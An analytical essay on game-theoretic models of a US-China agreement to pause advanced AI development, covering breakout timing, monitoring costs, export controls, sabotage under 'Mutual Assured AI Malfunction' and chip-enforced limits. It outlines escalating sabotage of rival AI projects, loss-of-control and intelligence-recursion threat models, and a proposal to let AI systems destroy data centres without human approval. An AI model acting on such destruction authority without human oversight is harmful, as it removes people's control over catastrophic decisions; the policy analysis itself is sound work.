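The leader can cheat as well. The main example gives the laggard a fixed 12 months to respond, although the leader's computing power is also growing. If the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, and its growing computing power shortens that time as the pause continues, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Unequal stakes in a race would also change when the agreement ends.

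### How much to trust the dates

Monitoring that only just deters cheating would still let 68 percent of breakouts succeed. To reduce this to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to work at about six times the rate, which would cost each country 5.2. Since each would gain only 1.5, neither would accept this unless the unit cost of monitoring fell from 27 to below 8.

The value of a breakout is also uncertain. If the laggard breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the laggard overtakes it only temporarily. After the restart, the leader uses its accumulated chips to reach AI that surpasses human scientists first, at month 39.6. The payoff of 3.2 for a successful breakout therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the laggard could use it for a military attack. If all that matters is who reaches that level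 first, the laggard has much less reason to cheat than Gan's main example assumes.

The payoffs are only illustrative, and they assume lower risks than Gan's own simulations, where a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would not restart. It would have only a 20 percent chance of surviving, so its half of the control would be worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 that development would cost. The laggard would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaking out.

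Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the leader's threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement is then supportable until month 10.4. The countries would need some other way to maintain the pause for the first six months, before the threat is credible.

A milder scenario doesn't help the pause last. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25 percent risk, a race between the two carries 28 percent. The threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for enough of it until month 5.3.

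Gan's assumption that computing power grows fourfold a year is easier to check against evidence. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With a doubling time of seven months, the agreement would end at about month 22 under Gan's equations.

Growth may also be slowing. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total computing power grew at that rate, the agreement would last until about month 27. These corrections matter less than the cost of monitoring, which nobody has yet measured.

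False alarms would make an agreement harder to keep than these dates suggest. But Gan's model also covers only one round of decisions at a time, and countries that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating.

### A five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a more ambitious plan, Plan A, which it recommends but does not forecast. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and make all AI research public so that others can see what each project is doing. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Development pauses in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and restarts in 2040. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

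A five-year pause would be far too long in Gan's main example. By its last months, a secret project would catch up in about 1.2 months, so monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. But computing power grows more slowly in Plan A's later years. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, quotes a supplement to the plan in which computing power grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040.

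Slower growth would make a large difference. If computing power doubled every year after the pause began, Gan's equations would put the end of the agreement at about month 42. If it grew by 58 percent a year, near the middle of the plan's range, the agreement would last about 65 months, slightly longer than the pause. (Both calculations keep everything else in Gan's main example the same.)

But other parts of Plan A shorten the time available. Laggards catch up with the leaders before the pause begins, so the relevant case is the one with near equals. The pause also comes at a much higher level of capability. In Gan's model, research goes ten times as fast with AI that surpasses human scientists as with AI that only automates engineering, even with the same chips.

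The largest problem may be the computing power that countries have built up before the pause. Forethought calculates that this computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With a response window of two weeks, monitoring would have to cost about a fourteenth of Gan's figure.

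The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this danger. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, making progress reversible is one of Plan A's four principles. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. China's would be in Canada, and their chips would need permission from the United States. A country that caught the other cheating could withhold permission and destroy the other's data centres.

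Destruction would undo much of the growth in computing power and so turn back Gan's clock. But the country that discovered the breakout would have to act within days, before the cheater could copy its new models elsewhere or defend its sites.

China might also prefer not to act, because if it destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own in return. Both sides would keep some chips in protected storage, but most of those would be American, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. In Gan's analysis, the leader faces a similar problem when a race is so dangerous that its threat to restart is not credible.

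Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This commitment device would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic for both economies. An AI system would need far better evidence than any inspection method can provide today before it could be trusted with that decision.

### Would a cap on computing power stop the clock?

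In Gan's model, if neither country added computing power after the pause began, the laggard would need about 15 months to catch up, no matter how late it started. The agreement could then last as long as the payoffs stayed the same.

The cap would have to come early. If the countries stopped adding chips after one year, the catch-up time would stay at about 10 months. After two years it would be about 6.6 months, already below the critical window, and they would have to remove chips or find cheaper ways to monitor each other. (These times follow from Gan's equations with computing power held constant.)

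Software can keep improving under a cap on chips. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed for the same performance every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, and this helped a secret project as much as extra chips would, the agreement would end at about month 27 even with a complete freeze on hardware. A real pause would slow research on algorithms, but companies would still look for cheaper ways to serve their customers. Under Plan A, they could also publish new algorithms that they were not allowed to use, and a cheater could adopt all of them at once.

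Forethought leans towards the opposite of Plan A, which would stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. This would leave less unused capacity for a breakout, but better software can leak to secret projects more easily than hardware. Extra computing power may also be a safer way to make AI more capable, because it lets developers run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning humans can't follow.

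Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but prefers to start with the cap because it is easier to reverse. Countries that regretted a cap could build more data centres, although this would take time, whereas countries that regretted building too many would have to destroy valuable property. Gan's results strengthen the case for a cap if the pause is to last several years, since each month of unrestricted building shortens the time a later breakout would need to succeed. If the pause is to last only a year or so, this matters less, and the economic cost of a cap may be harder to justify.

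## Who loses more by holding back, the leader or the laggard?

Most of the calculations so far assumed the same payoffs for both sides. In practice one side is usually ahead, and each can argue that it would lose more by holding back. The leader gives up the chance to extend its lead, while the laggard accepts second place for as long as the freeze lasts. Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to be harder to bring into an agreement.

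Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite result. Two states in their model each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins while pausing has no such risk. (Despite its name, a pause in this model is slow and fully safe development, so one of the states still wins in the end.)

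### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The outcome depends on four quantities. The capability gap Δ is the size of the lead. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. Loss of control reduces both states' payoffs by *D*, whoever caused it. Finally, σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger σ is, the less a lead matters.

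If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability.

Let *p* be the chance that a state's rival wins when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state will pause too as long as

*D* ≥ *Wp*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1.

If the rival races, the state will still pause as long as

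*D* ≥ 0.85*Wp*(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.15 − 1.

The two states differ only in *p*, which is higher for the laggard because its rival is more likely to win. The laggard must therefore fear a loss of control more than the leader does before it will pause.

Suppose Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, *W* = 1 and *D* = 2, so losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The table gives the average payoffs, with the leader's first. They follow from the model's formulas, but Roussel and colleagues do not report them.

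| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

In this example, only the laggard loses by holding back. The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. If the laggard pauses, racing would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 88 to 97 percent, which isn't worth a 15 percent risk of disaster. The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

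Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. Their other three outcomes are harmony (both pause), preemption (both race), and trust (both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other). The next table applies the formulas to three gaps, keeping *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *D* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
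| 0.1 | *D* below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | *D* below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

If *D* is 2, equally matched rivals are in a trust game and might agree to pause. If one leads by 0.1, they race, because the laggard is tempted to overtake and the leader is too close to its rival to pause. If the gap is 0.2, the leader is far enough ahead to pause alone.

Roussel and colleagues argue from polls, open letters and government summits that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely. The last row may complicate this, because as *D* rises from 1 to 4, the leader stops first while the laggard carries on.

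More uncertainty makes the laggard more willing to pause. If σ doubles to 0.2, the laggard's threshold falls from 3.56 to 1.57, and both states pause at the original *D* of 2. The model also assumes that racing costs nothing, so a laggard with almost no chance of winning may as well try. If racing were expensive, a laggard that expected to lose would have more reason to stop.

### Letting the laggard catch up

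In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader concedes by waiting while the laggard races to catch up, and both pace only after that. In their example with capabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, the leader's profits stay flat during the wait while the laggard's rise 35 percent to match them.

The laggard has a good reason not to slow down early, because the leader would then have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait at all. The leader may also race a little further before stopping if capability already exceeds safety, and it never stops if safety is far behind.

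The leader can hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model because nobody wins the race. A laggard that catches up gets an equal share of a growing market and then has the same reason as the leader to avoid disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a laggard that gets ahead takes the whole prize. A leader that believes whoever builds the first superintelligence will take everything will therefore not wait for anyone to catch up.

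### What the laggard expects from a race

Gan's agreement game, which found that a pause could be supported until month 18.9, gives each country half of the control over advanced AI whether they race or cooperate. The leader would probably expect more than half. The table shows what happens as its share changes.

| Leader's share of control | Laggard's payoff from cooperating | Detection needed to deter the laggard | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
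|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.68 | 25% | 25.7 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 32% | 18.9 |
| 55% | 2.32 | 38% | 10.8 |
| 60% | 2.14 | 43% | 2.9 |

Raising the leader's share from 50 to 55 percent shortens the pause by about eight months. The laggard then gains less from cooperating, but a successful breakout would still give it sole control, worth 3.2. Inspectors therefore have to catch cheating more often, and the laggard is willing to pay slightly less for the inspections.

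A long lead normally helps an agreement because the laggard needs more time to overtake the leader. But if the lead also gives the leader a larger share of the outcome, the laggard has less to lose by breaking the agreement. Gan treats the two effects separately, so the model can't show which would be larger in practice.

### When only the leader holds back

A leader might give up on an agreement and slow down alone. In Gan's simulations, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months while continuing its safety research lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent. But the laggard catches up by the end of the leader's 12-month pause, so a longer one would let it pull ahead.

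Slower development can also make the world less safe. Gan tests two domestic rules like those the AI Futures Project proposed, a monthly ceiling on risk and a requirement that labs do their research with older models. If the leader had no rival, these rules would lower its risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent. The table shows what happens when the laggard is racing. (Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

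| Leader's policy | Leader causes a catastrophe | Laggard causes a catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% |
| Research with older models | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% |

The first two rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable. That gives the laggard time to build systems that are nearly as powerful, and Gan assumes the laggard learns about safety only half as fast. The world then has two dangerous projects for longer instead of one for a short time. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls at the most dangerous stage.

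The increase from 80 to 97 percent depends on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes. If the laggard's project stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 99 percent both in a race and with the ceiling, and 97 percent with older models, so the rules make little difference.

Under that more pessimistic assumption, a leader can help most by giving its safety research away. Its 12-month pause would still leave a 94 percent risk, but the risk would fall to 47 percent if the laggard adopted half of the leader's safety progress.

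### What earlier laggards refused and accepted

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, with inspectors in every country and no veto over the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first.

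Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs, and would have known less about how to build them even after the American bombs were gone. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan in December 1946, and it could veto the plan in the Security Council. It tested a bomb in 1949. Stalin might have wanted a bomb whatever the United States offered, so a better offer could have failed too.

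The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Britain then had the largest navy, and the United States had the largest building programme. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage but settled for 60, after American codebreakers had read cables containing its delegates' instructions on the lowest ratio they could accept.

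In return, Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. The United States also scrapped ships it was still building. Japan's navy had been taking up about a third of the national budget, so Japan could hardly afford a race it was likely to lose. Japan later demanded equality and gave notice that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

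In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, it offered the Soviets a freeze on long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union refused, and by the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, it had nearly caught up in missile launchers. The interim agreement of 1972 let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, while the United States kept 1,054. The United States kept its advantages in bombers, which the agreement didn't count, and in missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

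The two sides had tried to limit those warheads in 1970. The United States, which had already tested them, proposed banning testing and deployment, with inspections. The Soviet Union, which had not, proposed banning production and deployment but not testing. Each wanted a freeze that suited its own position, and they agreed on neither. The Soviet Union began testing missiles with these warheads in 1973, and within a few years they were a major worry for American planners.

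No laggard accepted a bare freeze in any of the three cases, though three cases can't prove a rule. Japan's choice doesn't fit Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a state far behind has little reason to stop. The cost of the ships probably explains the mismatch, since the model includes no such cost. Advanced AI is expensive too, so a laggard that spends heavily and expects to lose might welcome a way out of the race.

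### What the United States and China want

The US government's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for stricter controls on exports of AI chips. Days later, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but neither country's plan offered to slow development.

The US and Chinese governments began to talk more in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports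 that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

China objects to a slowdown for different reasons. After Amodei called for one in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese government does see dangers in AI. The minister of state security had just listed six principal risks, including a threat to the country's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

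Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Their new dialogue also covers how to test models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow development.

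Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have told the other what it would want in exchange for holding back. The American position reflects the leader's fear of giving up an advantage. China's reaction to Amodei's essay was more about what the essay proposed for China.

### Do export controls make a bargain easier?

Amodei's essay urged the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that it also asked for action against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down, and Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself.

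The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that a US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said new chip restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

Gan's model supports the argument that controls allow more time for an agreement. If controls made the laggard's own research 25 percent slower, the laggard would need 13.5 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that had stopped. A joint pause would then be supportable until about month 24 instead of month 19.

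But controls that work also make the laggard expect less from a race. If the same controls raised the leader's expected share of control from 50 to 55 percent, the pause would be supportable only until about month 16. The controls would have to slow the laggard's research by about 37 percent just to make up for that change in its expectations. (These combined figures follow from Gan's equations, but the paper doesn't report them.)

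Controls could also fail to slow China for long. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that more restrictions will only push its companies towards self-sufficiency. A self-sufficient laggard is harder to deter. Gan's agreement would last only until month 2.5 if copying supplied 41 percent of the laggard's initial progress instead of 81 percent, with the same six-month lag. Controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are among the hardest for inspectors to count.

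Better protection against theft avoids some of these problems. In Gan's simple formula, cutting copying by 10 percent gains about 0.6 months, the same as cutting the laggard's own research by 10 percent. Better protection also gives the laggard less reason to build its own chip industry.

Export controls would help a bargain most if the United States were willing to trade them away. China has little reason to offer concessions in return for relief if the United States intends to keep the controls whatever China does. Amodei's essay called for both a slowdown and tighter controls, so China's only clear gain was a lower risk of catastrophe. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the November meeting left open, so the two sides still have something to trade.

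### What could compensate a laggard

A fairly small share of the prize could be enough to persuade the laggard to hold back, as long as it gets the share only while it does so. In the example from Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard races because racing is worth 0.21 to it and pausing only 0.12. If the leader promised it 10 percent of the prize for pausing, the laggard would do as well by pausing as by racing. The leader could promise up to 42 percent and still do better than if it paused alone. If the winner always gave the loser a share, even when the loser had raced, that share would have to be about 19 percent.

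Gan's game gives a similar result. When the leader expects 55 percent of control, paying a compliant laggard 0.18 makes the agreement supportable until about month 18 instead of month 10.8. Before monitoring costs, this would leave the leader with 2.50, compared with 1.12 in a race. Both calculations assume that the laggard believes the leader will pay.

The leader could compensate the laggard with access to the benefits of AI. Similarly, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and can expect help with it. An AI leader could offer medical discoveries, a share of revenue or the use of its models over the internet. It would be more reluctant to hand over the models themselves, because the laggard could use them to catch up. Even with only internet access, the laggard could learn something by copying the models'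 answers.

An agreement could also set unequal limits, stopping the leader at once and letting the laggard continue until it reaches the same level, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium. The laggard would no longer have to accept second place, but the leader would lose the time it needs to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, equals can't sustain an agreement if a six-month lead would be decisive. Unequal limits therefore suit countries that think a small lead isn't worth much.

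A treaty could instead let the laggard have more of something less dangerous, as SALT let the Soviet Union have more missile launchers. For example, it could allow China more computing power for serving customers while holding both countries to the same limit on capability research. Inspectors would have to make sure that China did not use that extra computing power for research.

Relief from export controls may be the offer China would value most, but it would also speed up a breakout. If relief made the laggard's own research 25 percent faster, the agreement in Gan's model would end about four months earlier. If relief also led the laggard to expect half of the control instead of 45 percent, the agreement would last eight months longer, for a net gain of about four. The United States could reduce that risk by selling chips only to data centres that inspectors can visit, which would also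 make the chips easier to count.

The leader can stop sending chips and revenue if the laggard cheats, but it can't take back knowledge or chips it has already delivered. As in a company merger, the laggard worries that deliveries will stop once it has closed its research programme. Small, regular deliveries are therefore safer for both. The two countries could also match each delivery to a step that the laggard can reverse, such as keeping a group of chips idle for another three months.

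## What can replace an enforcer between states?

If the United States or China broke an agreement to slow AI development, no court could force it to comply. The other country would have to respond itself, and could start racing again, sabotage the violator's project, use controls built into the violator's chips, or cut off trade. Whether any of these deters cheating depends mostly on how much a cheater can gain before the response takes effect.

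The threat to race again is weakest against a cheater with a long lead. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with the numbers they find reasonable, complying is worth 1 and cheating is worth 1.35 times the cheater's chance of winning. If the other country notices at once and races too, that chance is about 50 percent, so cheating is worth only about 0.68. If a secret head start raises the chance to 90 percent, cheating is worth about 1.22, even though the other country races as hard as it can.

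If a race carried more than a 33 percent chance of catastrophe, a country in this model would comply even if it were certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie print this condition as *d* > 1/*W*, but their formula implies *d* > 1 − 1/*W*.)

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage could stop a country that breaks an agreement and gets too far ahead for others to catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers. They expect rivals to disable any AI project that one country uses to try to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

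Their reasoning is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a country whether or not the rival can control it. Other countries therefore have a reason to attack the project in either case, and no treaty is needed to give them one. The attacks could become more severe in steps:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the model, its training data or the production of chips.
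3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To deter cheating, sabotage must do more than end the cheater's project. If a successful attack only ended the project and restored the agreement, the cheater with a 90 percent chance of winning would return to a payoff of 1. Cheating would carry no risk, so it would cheat even if the attack were very likely to succeed. If the attack also destroyed enough data centres to leave it with 0.8, a 52 percent chance of the attack succeeding would deter it. If the attack left it with 0.5, a 30 percent chance would be enough. These figures extend Aarne and Petrie's model, which doesn't include sabotage. Secretly spoiling a training run is the least provocative kind of sabotage, but it probably deters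 least.

### What would trigger an attack?

The clearest trigger Hendrycks and colleagues describe is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the project would make a decade of progress in a year. They expect that a US government project to build superintelligence, like the one the congressional commission recommended, would provoke China long before it succeeded.

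One objection is that nobody can say exactly when a project becomes intolerable. Companies already use AI to write much of their code, and the move to fully automated research may be gradual. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution. They want countries to make clear to each other how they would escalate, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether the site complied. These measures would help a country predict how its rival would attack, but the two would still have to agree on what justifies an attack.

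The same numbers show why an unclear threshold is dangerous. A country that let the cheater continue would get only 0.14. Suppose it could instead attack, with a 60 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of starting a war worth 0 to both countries. Attacking would then be worth 0.52, so the threat is credible. But if attacking an innocent rival would restart the race, the country would attack once it was about 54 percent sure the rival was cheating. At that level of confidence, close to half of its attacks would hit an innocent rival.

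### Hidden projects and escalation

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, putting a country's project underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips would be difficult, and adding more later would be harder still. Insiders and hackers could still reach the project, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten other targets.

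This is a good answer for one enormous site, but a project spread over many small ones would be harder to attack. A cheater may not need a large site, as the earlier example of 20 sites using 0.7 megawatts each showed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help if development one day needs less computing power or fewer large sites, but they treat this as a distant problem. Today's distributed training methods and the pace of algorithmic progress could bring it much sooner.

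Sabotage might also lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this risk by putting large data centres far from cities and by preparing cyberattacks that countries could use instead of missiles. They add that training runs often go wrong anyway, which would help conceal an attack. But an attack can't deter a country that doesn't know about it, and a country whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may blame its rival.

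Sabotage may only delay a determined country. Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. In AI, a delay is more useful if the country behind the sabotage uses it to catch up or to negotiate.

MAIM also requires each country to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues favour agreements not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They think companies should protect their models against terrorists but can't realistically keep out a superpower's spies. MAIM therefore conflicts with proposals to slow the race by making models much harder to steal. Better security would extend the leader's advantage, but it would also make a secret project harder for a rival to detect or disrupt.

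### Chips that refuse banned work

Controls built into chips could stop a violation without an attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining the guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie study with a tamper-proof enclosure for each AI chip.

The processor could enforce a set of rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety tests. It would accept new rules only if every approving country had signed them cryptographically. To stop owners from keeping old rules, each set would expire after perhaps three months, and the processor would then lock until its owner installed the next one.

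If the approving countries can't agree on new rules, the agreement needs a way to extend the old ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the countries extend them. But if the only countries are the United States and China, a majority means both, so either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign an extension. If one signature were enough, a country could approve stricter rules for everyone and secretly extend the old ones for itself.

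Under a simpler design, chips would need a regularly renewed operating licence that either country could withhold. Aarne and Petrie describe this mutual veto as a less explosive version of MAIM. The design resembles the permission system in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, but doesn't require each country to put its data centres within the other's reach.

### Are chip limits more stable than inspection?

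Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that relies on rules built into the chips. If inspectors catch a cheater under verification alone, the other country can immediately use all its own chips to respond. If a cheater finds a way around built-in rules, its rival's chips remain locked, and the cheater could keep them locked by refusing to approve new rules.

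If each of two countries has an independent 5 percent chance per year of finding such a flaw, the chance that neither finds one within five years is only 60 percent. A software flaw would be worse than one that required opening each chip, because a country could exploit it on millions of chips at once.

Rules enforced by chips have the advantage that a country can abandon them only gradually, by producing chips without the controls. It can abandon an inspection agreement overnight and turn all its computing power to the banned work, which could start a very fast and dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie would also expect chip limits to be more stable than inspections if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, because inspectors would be too slow. They did not consider such a rapid advantage plausible in 2025.

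The two approaches could work together. Inspectors could look for tampering, while the chips blocked the most dangerous work and gave inspectors evidence about the rest. A good design would also give both countries a quick way to unlock their chips if one of them cheated, although a cheater might try to exploit that.

### What engineers haven't proved

No one has shown that such a chip could resist a government with unlimited physical access to it. Aarne and Petrie note that the science of physical defences is less mature than cryptography, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules.

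Testing finished chips would catch only large-scale tampering during production. If inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding a compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only about 10 percent if there were 100. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, but stealing a finished model might take only one.

Countries would also have to trust the manufacturer not to leave a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. This might double the cost of the controls, from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, and the blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted.

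The chips already sold have no such controls. If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip has controls, old chips will provide only about 9 percent of the total after two years. But a cheater cares about how many uncontrolled chips it can get, and that number will not have fallen much. Countries would have to register the old chips and inspect the sites that use them.

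### Trade as a penalty

Trade restrictions are the easiest response to start, because governments already use them. No country can make the most advanced AI chips alone, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could deliberately keep it that way. China has its own leverage through rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations with China* (2025) that China would effectively end its export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies.

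Trade restrictions would do little to stop a breakout that had already begun, because the cheater would keep its existing chips. In Gan's main example, a laggard needs 12 months to catch up if it keeps adding chips and about 15 months if it adds none. Even an immediate and total embargo would therefore delay the laggard by only about three months.

An embargo's long-term cost may still deter a country that values its economy more than a chance of winning the AI race. Trade measures also suit doubtful or minor violations, since governments can reverse them and they don't speed up AI development. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has fewer sales left to stop if China breaks an agreement. Both countries also use trade restrictions in other disputes, so a new restriction might not look like a response to cheating.

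### How draft treaties combine these tools

Draft treaties usually combine limits on computing power with several kinds of enforcement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out the same basic approach in more detail.

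MIRI's draft limits the total number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The limit is strict enough to ban a training run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Running at full speed, the 16 H100 chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites would need two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval.

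Better algorithms would soon undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a legal training run could match one that had previously needed 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 used. The draft therefore also bans research that would make advanced AI or AI chips more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers and watch for changes in their employment.

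The United States and China would lead an executive council, each with a veto. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

This could work well against a smaller country that depends on imported chips, but enforcement against the two leading members, the United States and China, is much weaker. The whole council must consent to an inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch's 1946 nuclear plan would have removed the veto over punishment, but the Soviet Union did not accept the plan. MIRI's draft might be easier for both powers to sign, but it leaves them to rely on their own intelligence agencies and, ultimately, on threats like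 those in MAIM.

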